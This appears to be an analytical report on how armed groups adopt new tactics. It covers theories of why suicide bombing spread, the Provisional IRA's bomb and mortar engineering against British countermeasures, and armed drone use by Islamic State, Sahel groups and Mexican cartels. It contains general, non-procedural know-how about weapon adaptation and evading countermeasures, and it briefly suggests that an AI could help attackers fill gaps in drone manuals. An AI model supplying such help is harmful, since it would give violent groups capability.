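According to the theory, adopting a new method has a financial cost, in money and other resources, and also requires a group to change how it works. Members have to learn different routines, and some of them lose standing. To make these changes, the group draws on what Horowitz calls its organisational capital, meaning its ability to change its training, doctrine and structure.

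Suicide bombing is cheap but demands a lot of an organisation. Horowitz cites an estimate of about $150 for the materials of one bomb. Groups have traditionally trained members to avoid capture and withstand interrogation, which is pointless for a suicide bomber. They also have to find people willing to kill themselves, keep them committed and replace them. Hamas first used trained members, then began recruiting supporters for single attacks to avoid losing experienced people. The Tamil Tigers often attacked well-guarded targets and chose their attackers from an elite unit.

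Horowitz's main prediction, which he took from research on companies, is that armed groups find it harder to adopt methods that require new routines as the groups get older. Established makers of disk drives and chip-making equipment were good at improving their existing products but often did badly when a new product required different routines. In an armed group, a member who owes his position to his skill at hijacking has a reason to resist a method that makes this skill less important. A group with several layers of command also has more people who can block a change, which Horowitz calls veto points. He also expected groups that identify strongly with one way of fighting to find change difficult, but he had no reliable data on that or on how much groups experiment, so his statistical test relies on age.

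### How suicide bombing spread

The modern spread of suicide attacks began in Lebanon, though Russian revolutionaries and Japanese pilots had carried them out decades earlier. Hezbollah, then a new Shia movement, launched its first in November 1982, and the bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut in October 1983 made the method famous. Other groups soon copied it. *Killing Without Dying* (Kalyvas and Sánchez-Cuenca, 2004) cites a count in which Hezbollah carried out only a quarter of the suicide attacks in Lebanon between 1983 and 1986. The Tamil Tigers, a secular group, became the heaviest users, with 191 suicide attacks between 1981 and 2003, compared with 224 by all groups in the Middle East.

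Horowitz distinguishes direct diffusion, in which one group trains another, from indirect diffusion, in which a group copies what it has read or heard about. Hamas learned in both ways. In 1992 Israel deported 415 Palestinians, most of them Hamas members, to Lebanon, where some apparently trained with Hezbollah. Hamas also took ideas from reports of the Tamil Tigers' attacks.

Al-Qaeda's case is the best known. Horowitz, drawing on the 9/11 Commission's report, writes that Osama bin Laden decided in the mid-1990s that al-Qaeda should carry out a major attack of its own. Until then it had mostly financed, trained and supplied other groups. He sent senior commanders and operatives, including members of its Kenya cell, to learn from Hezbollah, even though the two groups disagreed about theology and Hezbollah had not carried out a suicide attack for years. RAND dates al-Qaeda's contacts with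 Hezbollah a little earlier. Bin Laden reportedly told his men to study the 1983 barracks bombing, and al-Qaeda used what they learned in its 1998 attacks on the US embassies in East Africa.

Horowitz concludes that wanting a new method is sometimes not enough, since al-Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members and still looked for a teacher. He adds that al-Qaeda could change easily because it had carried out hardly any operations of its own. The episode shows that al-Qaeda's leaders thought the teaching was worth having, but not that they would have failed without it.

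Nearly every group that took up suicide bombing between 1982 and mid-2006 had a direct or indirect connection to an earlier user, and most of these connections led back to Hezbollah or al-Qaeda. *Twenty-first Century Diffusion Patterns*, a thesis on armed groups, also found that between 1981 and 2000 the method passed between groups in the same social network. However, groups may have decided to adopt the method first and then looked for someone to teach them. Horowitz replies that groups would not seek help unless there was something to learn. This is a good argument that knowledge mattered, but it doesn't show whether contact with Hezbollah or al-Qaeda made groups want to use suicide attacks.

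In Horowitz's view, the hardest part of a suicide attack was persuading members to kill themselves and coping with their loss. The mechanics took less effort, so better technical advice would have removed only a small part of the difficulty.

### What the statistics show

Horowitz began with 823 groups in a database from RAND and the Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism. He kept the 233 that had made more than one attack and killed at least one person, because some of the others may have existed only in name or formed for a single attack. Of these 233, 41 had used suicide attacks by mid-2006. He measured a group's age as the years from its founding to 2006.

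He then estimated how each trait relates to the odds of adoption (the chance that a group adopts divided by the chance that it does not), holding the other traits constant. The right-hand column below converts his coefficients into changes in those odds.

| Trait | Coefficient | Odds of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra year of age | −0.048 | 5% lower |
| Religious motivation | 1.887 | 6.6 times as high |
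| Strong link to al-Qaeda | 1.874 | 6.5 times as high |
| Origin in Israel, Gaza or the West Bank | 1.943 | 7.0 times as high |
| Origin in Lebanon | 1.574 | 4.8 times as high |
| Nationalist or separatist motivation | 0.729 | No statistically significant difference |

A fall of five percent a year compounds to 38 percent over ten years. The other estimates are imprecise. For example, the 95 percent confidence interval for the al-Qaeda link runs from about 1.5 to 29 times. The result for nationalist groups is evidence against the political scientist Robert Pape's argument that foreign occupation drives suicide bombing. It isn't decisive, because a group can be nationalist without living under occupation.

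When Horowitz let the effect of age differ between religious and non-religious groups, he found an effect only among the religious ones. Their estimated chance of adopting was between 50 and 60 percent in the first five years, 27 percent by year 15 and 15 percent by year 22. For non-religious groups, it never exceeded about 8 percent. Horowitz thinks religious networks gave young groups access to experienced teachers. But 69 of the 75 religious groups he identified were Islamic, and none of the other six adopted, so he could not tell whether religion in general or contact among Islamist groups explained the pattern.

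### The groups that held back

The theory is meant to explain why some of the best-known terrorist groups of the 1970s adopted suicide bombing late or never. *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2008) argues that the most successful groups of that period found the method exceptionally hard to adopt.

Fatah, the largest faction of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), had long experience of hijackings and armed assaults. It adopted suicide attacks well after its younger rivals, Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and only during the second Palestinian uprising, which began in 2000. It did so through a new body, the Al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigades, which fits the theory because a new unit has fewer established routines to change.

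Neither the Provisional IRA nor the Basque group ETA ever adopted suicide bombing. Horowitz points out that the IRA was more than a decade old when suicide bombing reappeared and had a command structure modelled on a regular army. It also judged its operations by the safety of its own members, the casualties and economic damage it caused, the public reaction and how well it avoided killing civilians. An attack that required a member's death would fail by the first of these standards. But the IRA chose these standards, so it may have rejected suicide attacks because its leaders didn't want them, not because the organisation was too rigid to carry them out.

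The IRA did look for a substitute. In October 1990 it forced two men to drive car bombs to military targets by threatening their families. Horowitz does not count this as adoption because the drivers were not members. Kalyvas and Sánchez-Cuenca report that the IRA soon stopped because Catholics in Northern Ireland were appalled. This suggests that it knowingly gave up the tactical advantages for the sake of its supporters.

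### Did Horowitz measure age?

In *The spread of military innovations* (2014), Andrea and Mauro Gilli reanalysed the data and concluded that it does not support the theory. Horowitz replied, and they answered him in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015).

Their most damaging objection is to how Horowitz measured age. He subtracted each group's founding year from 2006, even if the group had dissolved long before. Two groups that each lasted one year, one founded in 1983 and the other in 2005, therefore have ages of 23 and 1. A high age means only that a group formed early, and the group may not have survived long enough to become bureaucratic.

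An invented example shows how this could produce the same result even if bureaucracy had no effect. Suppose 100 groups form in 1985 and another 100 in 2004, and each lasts exactly one year. Five of the earlier groups and 30 of the later ones use suicide attacks, because the method became famous in between. If age is counted from founding to 2006, the earlier groups are 21 years old and the later ones 2, so adoption appears to fall steeply with age even though all the groups lasted equally long.

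Something like this may have happened in the real data, since 18 of the 41 adopters formed after the 11 September 2001 attacks. The attacks and the war on terror that followed may have created groups that wanted to use suicide bombing from the start.

Horowitz replied that the theory is about whether a group formed before or after the innovation. He argued that groups founded before 1981 had settled into other methods and should be less likely to adopt suicide attacks than groups founded later. Gilli and Gilli answered that this changes the explanation. A group active from 1977 to 1987 would have seen few suicide attacks, whereas one active from 1987 to 1997 would have seen the campaigns of the Tamil Tigers and Hamas. The later group might adopt the method because it had more examples to imitate, however flexible or rigid its organisation was.

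Horowitz also ran new tests that accounted for when each group was last active and left out groups that had ended before 1987. Gilli and Gilli welcomed this as a way to deal with unequal exposure, but the tests can't rule out an effect of 11 September.

He also cited the ages of groups when they first used the method, which were mostly low even in the early years. These are actual ages, so they avoid the counting problem, but they cover only the groups that adopted. If most terrorist organisations last less than a year, as Rapoport estimated, most adopters would be young even if age made no difference. A fair test would compare the ages of adopters and non-adopters in the same year.

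### Were the other groups unable, or did they have no need?

Horowitz assumed that groups under constant threat of destruction would all have an interest in a method as effective as suicide bombing. On that assumption, the 192 groups in his data that never used it appear to have been incapable of adopting it. Gilli and Gilli saw no reason to believe that they all shared that interest. A group that can reach its targets by ordinary means gains little from sacrificing its members.

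They measured a group's incentive by the number of tanks and other armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the opposing army, reasoning that a heavily mechanised army is harder to attack conventionally. They found that groups facing such armies were more likely to use suicide attacks. With this incentive included, the key variable in adoption capacity theory missed the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance in seven of nine models. Organisational capacity may still have an effect, but in most of the models that effect could not be distinguished from zero.

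Horowitz objected that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as bases and police stations, which armoured vehicles may do little to protect, and that Hamas bombed Israeli buses in the 1990s. The vehicle data also stopped in 2001, just before the decade with the most suicide attacks. Gilli and Gilli conceded that the measure was imperfect but thought a state was unlikely to protect its patrols and neglect its bases. They found that 64.5 percent of suicide attacks were on security targets, 12.2 percent on political targets and 23.3 percent on civilian ones. If security and political targets are generally well protected, about three-quarters of the attacks fit their explanation.

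That figure covers only attacks by groups that had already adopted the method, so it can't show why other groups didn't. Some political targets may also have had little protection.

Horowitz also suspected that the pattern might exist only because weak groups turn to terrorism against strong states. Gilli and Gilli pointed out that, if so, many more than 41 of the 233 groups should have used suicide attacks. Their result held when they controlled for national wealth. They also used vehicle figures from 1981, before the modern attacks began, so the attacks could not have caused states to buy the vehicles.

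Horowitz had already argued in his 2010 article that tactical need alone cannot explain why the IRA and ETA did not adopt suicide attacks, since both fought well-equipped states and wanted to inflict casualties. Gilli and Gilli, who included the IRA among their case studies, believe that groups took up suicide attacks and gave them up because the balance of forces changed. Elsewhere, though, they have argued that organisational obstacles limit the spread of drone warfare.

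### Would size be a better measure than age?

Gilli and Gilli also questioned whether age was the right trait to measure, because the business research that Horowitz used often concerns the difficulties of large firms, some of them young. They sorted the groups into four sizes, from fewer than a hundred members to more than ten thousand. If rigidity were the obstacle, large groups should adopt less often, but larger size had no effect in some of their models and made adoption more likely in others.

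Horowitz said that size was the wrong test of his theory, although he had suggested in a footnote to his article that data on size, if anyone could find it, might show that large groups are slower to adopt. He also objected that the size bands were too broad, since one combined groups of 100 with groups of 1,000. His own tests with different bands gave similar results. He thinks a group may have to be large enough to carry out a new method but small enough to change, which would make any simple relationship between size and adoption hard to find.

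Horowitz cites a 2008 study by Victor Asal and Karl Rethemeyer, who found that larger organisations kill more people, probably because they can draw on more varied skills and experience. They found no such effect for age. A large group may therefore kill more people with the weapons it has without being any more likely to change them.

Results for suicide bombing may be a poor guide to CBRN weapons, because money and materials are only a small part of what makes suicide bombing hard to adopt. Horowitz notes that a suicide attack with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon could be extremely expensive, which would add a financial barrier to the organisational one.

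### Volunteers and culture

Braun and Genkin (2014), in *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings*, think existing accounts leave out culture. They argue that suicide bombing spreads more easily in collectivist societies, which value the group above the individual, because terrorist groups there can recruit attackers more easily and face less public anger for sending them to die. They tested this with event history analysis, which follows groups over time to find traits that make adoption more likely, and found a strong correlation between collectivism and adoption.

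Genkin gave a simpler version of the argument in *One-for-all cultures foster suicide bomber terrorism* (Friedlander, 2013), a Cornell University news release. He asked why no terrorist organisation based in Europe or North America had adopted such an effective tactic, and suggested that people in individualist cultures accept risky missions but not orders to die. But the correlation is hard to interpret, because collectivist societies may differ from individualist ones in many other ways, including how much war and repression people there have lived through. The Russian anarchists and revolutionaries of the 1900s are also hard to reconcile with the argument, because several of them blew themselves up even though Kalyvas and Sánchez-Cuenca describe their individualism as extreme.

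Collectivism would reduce both a shortage of recruits, which limits what a group can do, and fear of public anger, which gives its leaders a reason not to try. Culture therefore does not separate ability from desire either.

### "Could not" and "did not want to"

Kalyvas and Sánchez-Cuenca ask separately whether an organisation's leaders wanted suicide attacks and whether any of its members were willing to die in one. They offer examples and hypotheses but no statistical test. Still, their examples include the clearest evidence of groups that considered suicide attacks and did not use them.

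| | Members willing to die | No members willing to die |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaders in favour** | Hezbollah, Hamas and the Tamil Tigers used suicide attacks | The FARC in Colombia planned an attack but had no volunteer |
| **Leaders against** | ETA turned down a volunteer | No attack, and probably no record of why |

The FARC, a Marxist guerrilla group, wanted to crash an aircraft into the presidential palace when Álvaro Uribe took office in 2002. None of its members volunteered, so it offered $2 million to the family of any pilot who would do it, and the police foiled the plan. This is a fairly clear case of "could not", because the group had money and willing leaders but no one prepared to die.

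In the late 1990s, a member of ETA offered to die in an attack on the king of Spain, whom the group had tried to kill several times. José Javier Arizcuren, one of ETA's leaders, wrote back that the leadership did not in principle agree with a member blowing himself up. He suggested a very dangerous attack instead, from which the member might still escape. Outsiders know that ETA had this choice only because the Spanish police intercepted the letter. A database would record only that ETA never carried out a suicide attack, and Horowitz would attribute this to the group's age.

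Even this letter does not settle the matter, because Arizcuren gave no reasons. He may have objected on moral grounds or feared losing support. He may also have been defending the way ETA had always fought, which is the kind of resistance Horowitz expects in an old organisation. A veto point is a person who opposes the change, so the same refusal can mean both that the leader was unwilling to adopt the method and that the volunteer's faction was unable to.

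If one man's attachment to old methods was the obstacle, his arrest or a split in the group could quickly remove it. But if the leaders were responding to their supporters, their successors would probably decide the same way. Only a group's internal records could show which reading is correct. In an interview with CNAS (2010), an American security think tank, Horowitz himself asked whether there would ever be enough evidence to observe veto points inside terrorist groups.

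## What did the Provisional IRA's weapons engineering achieve?

Few armed groups have had as much capacity to develop weapons as the Provisional IRA. It had technical specialists, places to test their work, foreign suppliers and almost three decades of fighting in which to learn. It became very good at making bombs and mortars but never adopted a different class of weapon, which suggests that a lack of capacity is not all that keeps groups from complex weapons.

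### A department for engineering

The IRA emerged from a split among Irish republicans in 1969 and fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland until its final ceasefire in 1997. The engineering department at its headquarters developed weapons, and local units used them. This arrangement suited a group whose leaders had only loose control over its members. Local commanders often chose their own targets, and some saw headquarters as little more than a source of weapons and cash, but they could still use what the engineers produced.

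Members also specialised. *Beyond binary*, a study of the roles people play in extremist groups, cites research by Paul Gill and John Horgan that found at least five roles in the IRA: gunman, bomber, bomb-maker, gunrunner and a criminal role that supported the others. One person could fill several, but a member who planted a bomb did not have to know how to make one. Bomb-makers could therefore gain experience without risking capture in every attack, although some died when their own bombs exploded.

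The engineers could work across the border in the Republic of Ireland, where British soldiers had no authority to follow them. After a reorganisation in the late 1970s, IRA members in most of the Republic were assigned to raise money, store weapons and train recruits for the campaign in the north. The Republic was only a partial safe haven, because the Irish police arrested IRA members and seized their weapons.

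Because the IRA had an engineering department, its weapons work depended less on any one person than a lone expert's workshop would. Its work on mortars did not stop when its director of engineering went to prison. The Tamil Tigers also had a research programme, but it relied heavily on their chief explosives expert. When a Sri Lankan air raid wounded him in the late 1990s, the group's leader reportedly first asked whether the expert's brain was all right. The story comes from *Breaching the Fortress Wall* (2007), RAND's study of how armed groups in four conflicts responded to the technology that governments used against them.

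Some of the IRA's progress came from outside help. Libya sent it several large shipments of weapons and factory-made explosives in the mid-1980s, before French customs officers intercepted another in 1987. These supplies gave the bomb-makers better materials than they could produce themselves, so it is hard to say how much of the later improvement was due to their skill.

### Innovation in seven years out of 29

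*Tactical Innovation and the Provisional Irish Republican Army* (Gill, 2017) charts the group's "radical" innovations in IED technology over time, along with what drove them, to show when they were frequent or rare. It also examines where each innovation first appeared, to find out which IRA units were responsible.

The IRA was one of the most technically capable armed groups in the world and operated across all six counties of Northern Ireland for 29 years, but its radical innovations in bombs came from only two areas and only seven of those years. It may have made many smaller improvements in the other years. Most of the innovations that Gill calls radical would count as incremental on Dolnik's definition, because even a very different bomb is the same type of weapon.

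The concentration of innovation in two areas suggests that access to information was not the main constraint. Units elsewhere were in the same organisation and could get weapons and training from the same headquarters, but they didn't produce similar innovations. The two areas may have had more skilled people, more freedom to experiment or more reason to try something new. Secrecy may also have kept other units from learning about the work and building on it.

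The IRA had engineers for most of the campaign, so their presence alone cannot explain why innovations came in some years and not in others. Gill interprets this pattern using research on creativity in organisations. An earlier article, *Malevolent creativity in terrorist organizations*, had used the same field to consider what prompts terrorist groups to innovate and which organisational traits encourage it, since researchers had paid much more attention to how groups imitate one another. An obvious possibility is that the IRA innovated in response to the British authorities, who kept making its existing weapons less effective.

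### How the two sides answered each other

The British army was unprepared for a bombing campaign when it deployed to Northern Ireland in 1969. Its specialists still dealt with bombs much as their predecessors had in the nineteenth century, with one or two men working on the device by hand, according to *The development of the British approach to improvised explosive device disposal* (2015), a Cranfield University thesis. Seventeen of the army's ammunition technical officers and three other members of disposal teams died in Northern Ireland, most of them in the early 1970s.

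Bomb disposal later became safer even though the bomb-makers were getting better. The thesis attributes this mainly to changes in how the disposal teams thought about the job. They studied each fatal incident and turned the lessons into principles and rules that every team could follow. Over the 38 years to 2007, the army dealt with more than 56,000 incidents, about four a day, and made more than 6,300 devices safe. Many of the other incidents were presumably hoaxes, false alarms or bombs that had already exploded. The totals also include other armed groups' bombs, so they don't measure the IRA's failure rate.

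Bomb disposal was only one part of the contest. RAND describes a series of British measures and IRA replies, of which these are the main ones that concerned weapons:

| British measure | IRA reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming the radio signals that set off bombs | Changed its triggers and made more use of snipers | Repeated changes on both sides |
| Restricting explosives and their ingredients | Made more of its own explosives and used incendiaries | Reportedly fewer bombings, but no end to them |
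| Fortifying police stations and closing city centres to traffic | Used mortars and larger vehicle bombs, or attacked elsewhere | More damage to surrounding buildings |
| Armouring vehicles | Developed weapons that could penetrate armour | Armoured vehicles became vulnerable again |
| Moving troops by helicopter | Sought surface-to-air missiles | Largely unsuccessful |
| Training teams to disarm bombs quickly | Gave shorter warnings and attacked the teams | Harder and more dangerous work for the teams |

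RAND gives few dates for these moves, so its account shows how each side responded but not how long a typical cycle lasted. The dates of some well-known attacks give a rough idea. The IRA was using crude home-made mortars by the early 1970s. It took more than a decade to get from these to the weapon used in its deadliest mortar attack, which killed nine police officers at their station in Newry in February 1985. Six years later it fired mortars at 10 Downing Street while the prime minister was meeting his colleagues, and killed nobody.

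Moving an attack to a less protected place required no new weapon and could be quicker. In July 1993 the authorities put a security cordon around London's financial district, which the IRA had hit with two very large bombs in just over a year. The next bomb of that size in London exploded in Docklands, outside the cordon, in February 1996. The gap was 31 months, but the IRA had been on ceasefire for 17 of them.

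### What the replies cost

A countermeasure can be worthwhile even if a group eventually defeats it. RAND points out that it works until the group understands it and finds a way around it. How long that takes depends on the technology and on how well the group learns. If another group has already found a way around the countermeasure and shares it, the countermeasure may stop working almost at once.

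The IRA often found solutions without knowing much about the technology it faced. But at one point its bombs stopped going off as planned, and it had no practical way to find out why. Its members had to keep changing things until something worked, which RAND says took a good deal of time and effort. An expert adviser might have shortened this process, though the members would still have had to test each suggestion.

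Other British countermeasures forced members to take extra precautions in every operation. Brendan Hughes, a senior IRA member, said British technology had effectively brought the group "to a standstill". Officials whom RAND interviewed thought this burden mattered most in England, where the IRA worked in small, isolated cells. In Northern Ireland, it had enough people and resources to handle the extra work and keep operating. Better technical advice would have done little about a shortage of people to do that work.

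The engineers' main achievement was therefore to keep the IRA able to attack. If they had not developed new triggers, mortars and explosives, British countermeasures would probably have greatly weakened the group's bombing campaign by the 1980s. But much of their work only restored abilities the group had lost, and none of it forced Britain to leave Northern Ireland.

### Why only better bombs and mortars?

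The IRA did not move to another class of weapon largely because it did not need to. British measures usually blocked one way of using a bomb and left others open. The IRA could change the trigger, build a larger bomb, fire over a wall or choose another target, all of which were easier than mastering an unfamiliar weapon. This fits Hoffman's view that groups prefer proven methods, but it also shows how inventive a group can be within those methods.

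The search for surface-to-air missiles is an exception, because the IRA clearly needed something new. British forces used helicopters to carry troops over roads where the IRA could have attacked them, and to watch its members from the air. The IRA's supporters were unlikely to object to an attack on a military helicopter. The group tried for years to build a missile or obtain missiles abroad, and mostly failed. Lack of interest and political restraint can't explain that failure, so the obstacle must have been capacity, including access to suppliers.

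It is unknown whether the IRA could have made chemical or biological weapons. RAND's account of its weapons includes no such project, but RAND was studying responses to countermeasures and may not have looked for abandoned ideas. If the IRA never tried to make these weapons, its record can't show whether it could have. Its engineers had experience in explosives, electronics and metalwork, which would have been of limited use in a biological laboratory.

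The IRA probably ruled out such weapons for political reasons before testing whether it could build them. It often telephoned warnings before its bombs exploded, partly to protect its image, and its larger bombs damaged the homes and businesses of people whose support it wanted. A chemical attack would have put its image and support at even greater risk. The IRA also rejected suicide bombing, which would have been far easier technically.

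These reasons lead to different predictions about expert advice. The IRA wanted missiles and couldn't get them, so a knowledgeable adviser might have helped it build one, but probably couldn't have helped it obtain parts or find a seller. The group didn't want chemical weapons, and advice wouldn't have changed that. If it had decided to try anyway, its long experience of running a weapons programme might have made the advice more useful to it than to a group starting from nothing.

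### Did the IRA teach the FARC?

In August 2001 Colombian authorities arrested three Irish men in Bogotá and accused them of training the FARC. The men had been in an area the government had handed over to the FARC during peace talks, and were travelling on false passports. They said they had come to observe the peace process.

RAND accepted that the training took place. Its news release on *Sharing the Dragon's Teeth*, quoted in the post *Colombia* on the Northern Irish politics blog Slugger O'Toole, describes the IRA teaching the FARC about remotely detonated bombs, mortars and guerrilla tactics. The release credits this training with improving the FARC's ability to fight in cities in 2001. In return, the IRA reportedly received cash and the freedom to experiment with its own weapons.

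According to a report made public by the BBC and described in The Washington Times (2002), the IRA's engineering department went to Colombia because the political climate meant it could no longer test weapons in the Republic of Ireland. Colombia reportedly gave it "free range" to try out prototypes. If this is true, even engineers with decades of experience still needed somewhere to test their work. But the report appeared before the trial, and no court had examined its claims.

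Similarities between IRA and FARC mortars do not prove that the IRA shared its technology. In 2001, The Irish Times' *Financial reasons may be behind \`technology' swap* reported that, three months before the arrests, Jane's Intelligence Review had described an apparent exchange of mortar technology between the IRA, the FARC and ETA. Irish security sources agreed with this assessment. But the newspaper added that similar mortars had appeared in Iran, Sri Lanka, El Salvador and the Middle East. The FARC could have learned from someone else, copied a weapon or developed a similar one independently.

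Colombian courts also disagreed about whether the three men had trained the FARC. In April 2004 a judge acquitted them of that charge and convicted them only of using false passports. An appeal court reversed the acquittal that December and sentenced them to 17 years in prison, but they had already left the country. Some exchange between the two groups seems likely, given the men's false passports and their presence in FARC territory. How much the FARC learned is much less certain, and the FARC, which had been fighting since the 1960s, could have improved its tactics without foreign help.

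If the FARC did pay for training, it valued experienced teachers even though it already had money, territory and decades of practice. RAND (2007) noted that counter-terrorism analysts often concentrate on people with CBRN skills, but found that experts in conventional explosives also matter because they can take their knowledge from one group to another. The IRA's engineers were such experts, and their skills were still valuable after the IRA's own campaign had ended.

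## Why did armed drones spread so quickly?

Armed drones are the main exception to the rule that groups keep to the weapons they know. The IRA tried for years to get a weapon that could bring down helicopters and mostly failed. Islamic State, which seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, had shown an interest in drones by 2013 and was carrying out dozens of drone bombings a month by early 2017. Armed groups in Africa and drug cartels in Mexico have since begun using armed drones too. Drones are only a partial exception, because most of them are a new way to deliver a familiar explosive, either a grenade or a small IED.

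### How Islamic State built a drone force

In October 2016, Kurdish soldiers in Iraq brought down an Islamic State drone and took it back to their base to inspect it. A bomb hidden inside killed two of them, the first people the group is known to have killed with a drone. In January 2017 the group released a video of modified consumer drones dropping small munitions on people, vehicles and tanks. Around that spring it was carrying out between 60 and more than 100 such attacks a month across Iraq and Syria (Rassler, 2018, *The Islamic State and Drones*).

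The attacks killed a little more than a dozen people, according to military officials, but they injured many more and disrupted the fighting. A surgeon in Mosul estimated that his hospital received at least ten people a day with drone injuries. General Raymond Thomas, the head of US Special Operations Command, said that the Iraqi advance nearly stopped when 70 drones were in the air within 24 hours. The troops could only fire back with small arms.

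Rassler thinks the group had planned its seemingly sudden campaign for at least a year. His main evidence is a set of 21 documents, apparently from 2015, that the researcher Vera Mironova obtained in Mosul. Rassler and two co-authors analysed them in a 2017 report for the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy. Most are equipment lists and receipts. Two are mission reports on a standard four-page form, with a checklist, boxes for success or failure and space for comments. Both reports were for training flights, but the form listed six types of mission, two of which were attacks, so the group was already thinking about armed drones in 2015.

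The drone unit belonged to a brigade under the group's Committee of Military Manufacturing and Development, which received the same form from two different provinces. Other papers from Mosul, described by the Emirati newspaper The National, contained instructions for operators to write daily mission reports and a monthly report on any difficulties. If operators followed them, the group would have had a routine way to find out why flights failed. RAND could rarely find evidence of such a routine in the groups it studied. But an order to write reports doesn't prove that anyone wrote or read them, and 21 documents are probably a tiny fraction of the programme's paperwork.

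Islamic State bought drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Nine companies in the United States and Canada sold parts to a network run by two Bangladeshi brothers, although investigators believe this equipment was for a project to counter American drones. The other seven sold finished drones. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons, identified these seven from only nine drones recovered in the field, so Islamic State probably had more suppliers.

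The supply of drones was hard to cut off. An air strike killed one of the brothers in December 2015, and police in Britain and Bangladesh arrested several of his associates within days. Spanish police say the other brother went on sending drones and parts to the group until they arrested him in September 2017. The bombing campaign peaked between the air strike and that arrest. Drones are an ordinary consumer product with many sellers, so a group that loses one supplier can go to another.

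Rassler also credits centralised manufacturing for the programme's growth. The evidence is strongest for rockets and mortars, for which a central authority set specifications, collected production figures and checked quality. He infers that the group ran its drone workshops similarly, and the mission forms support this.

Reported sightings of the group's drones had fallen to seven in September 2017. Over the summer, US aircraft had bombed its depots, workshops and pilot schools and killed eight commanders said to be responsible for the drones. The manufacturer DJI had programmed its products not to fly over large parts of Iraq and Syria. The group had also lost Mosul, and with it much of the space and equipment that Rassler considers critical to the programme. These setbacks came so close together that it is hard to say which did the most damage.

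### The Sahel, seven years later

African groups were slow to copy Islamic State's use of drones in the Middle East. According to Milnes and Lyammouri (2025), these groups made only limited use of drones until mid-2024. Some had used them since about 2020 to film attacks or watch their targets, but they adopted armed drones later.

Armed drones spread quickly once they reached the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) records 245 drone incidents involving armed groups in seven countries in and around the region between September 2023 and July 2026. Four groups now use armed drones there: Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), an al-Qaeda affiliate; the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a separatist movement in northern Mali; and two branches of Islamic State.

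| Group | First armed drone attack | Later development |
|---|---|---|
| JNIM | September 2023 | Attacks in Mali, Burkina Faso and Togo by April 2025 |
| FLA | July 2024, through an earlier coalition | Anti-tank warheads by June 2025; about 25 drones in one attack in March 2026 |
| Islamic State West Africa Province | December 2024 | Drones combined with mortars and ground assaults |
| Islamic State Sahel Province | May 2025 or January 2026 (sources differ) | Assault on the main military airfield in Niger |

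The delay between one group adopting a capability and the next doing so has fallen to as little as two months, according to Lyammouri and Milnes. Other counts of attacks are lower. Ladd Serwat of ACLED, a conflict-monitoring organisation, gives a figure of more than 100 cases since 2023 (cited in Muresan, 2026), but it covers only jihadist groups in West Africa, which excludes the FLA.

Experienced people seem to have carried much of the skill from place to place. *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack* (Dass, 2025) cites a United Nations report that 13 Islamic State trainers from the Middle East reached the Lake Chad basin in late 2024, around the time the group's West African branch began its drone attacks. An FLA officer linked to its drone operations joined JNIM in mid-2024, and JNIM's drone activity then increased. His move doesn't explain why JNIM started using drones, since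 its first drone attack came months before he arrived.

Islamic State supporters also publish drone manuals online. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, concluded that the manuals make it easier to start but don't prepare a reader for an operation on their own. An AI system that could answer follow-up questions might fill some of the gaps they leave. But Islamic State had been distributing written material for years and still sent 13 people to another continent.

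JNIM carries out the most drone attacks in the region but has shown no new capability for more than a year. It mostly drops IEDs from reusable drones, so it can attack often without using up its supply of drones. This looks like the conservatism Hoffman described, with drones now among the familiar weapons. The FLA attacks less often but has kept introducing new methods.

Lyammouri and Milnes think a shortage of drones, rather than a lack of capability, probably keeps these groups from doing more damage. The groups have tried advanced methods but rarely use them on a large scale. Ukraine produced an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024, which no group could approach without an industry or a state sponsor. The judgement about the shortage relies partly on a model that adapts Ukrainian training data to the Sahel, so it is less certain than the record of incidents.

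When the FLA and JNIM seized parts of the Malian city of Kidal in April 2026, the FLA's footage showed only four drone strikes. Lyammouri and Milnes attribute the small number to limits on operators, equipment and reliability. Skilled operators are part of a group's capability, so capability may matter more than their main conclusion suggests. Expert advice would not fix a shortage of drones. It might shorten an operator's training, but the operator would still need to practise.

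Weak defences have helped the groups too. Lyammouri and Milnes found that defenders used counter-drone systems in only ten of the 245 incidents. In one of these, the FLA attacked a base at Gao with 25 drones in March 2026, and a Russian air-defence system reportedly shot down 12 of them. Satellite images taken the next day showed no major damage.

### Cartels and the influence of Ukraine

Mexican cartels fight mainly for profit, but they adopted armed drones at about the same time as many political groups. In October 2017, police in the state of Guanajuato arrested four men who had a rifle and a drone carrying an explosive. Rassler suggests they may have been copying Islamic State, a distant group whose ideology they did not share.

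*Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels, 2021-2025* (Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues, 2026) is a study for NCITE, a counter-terrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. It records 221 incidents over the five years, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal. Only 27 were fatal, and they killed 77 people in total. That is about 0.35 deaths per incident, compared with an average of 2.2 per terrorist incident worldwide in 2024. The two figures come from different datasets, but the gap is large enough to suggest that drones did not spread because they kill more people.

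Who carried out these attacks is much less certain. The researchers linked 42 of them to the Jalisco New Generation Cartel, more than to any other named group, but could not identify the group behind another 136. A group's use of drones can also rise and fall sharply. La Nueva Familia Michoacana, another cartel, carried out 20 attacks in 2024, 15 of them within three days, and only two in 2025.

Most victims were civilians or members of rival gangs or community defence forces, though attacks on police and soldiers seem to be increasing. In August 2024, Mexico's army acknowledged for the first time that cartel drones had killed some of its soldiers, according to KEDT (2026), a public broadcaster in Texas.

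Islamic State's first fatal drone attack came more than five years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so the war did not start the spread of armed drones. But it has given armed groups new methods to copy. Russian and Ukrainian forces use fibre-optic drones because they are harder to jam. The FLA has reportedly used them in Mali, and the Jalisco cartel has experimented with them. Ukrainian military intelligence has also allegedly supplied Malian rebels with drones and training.

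### What made adoption so easy?

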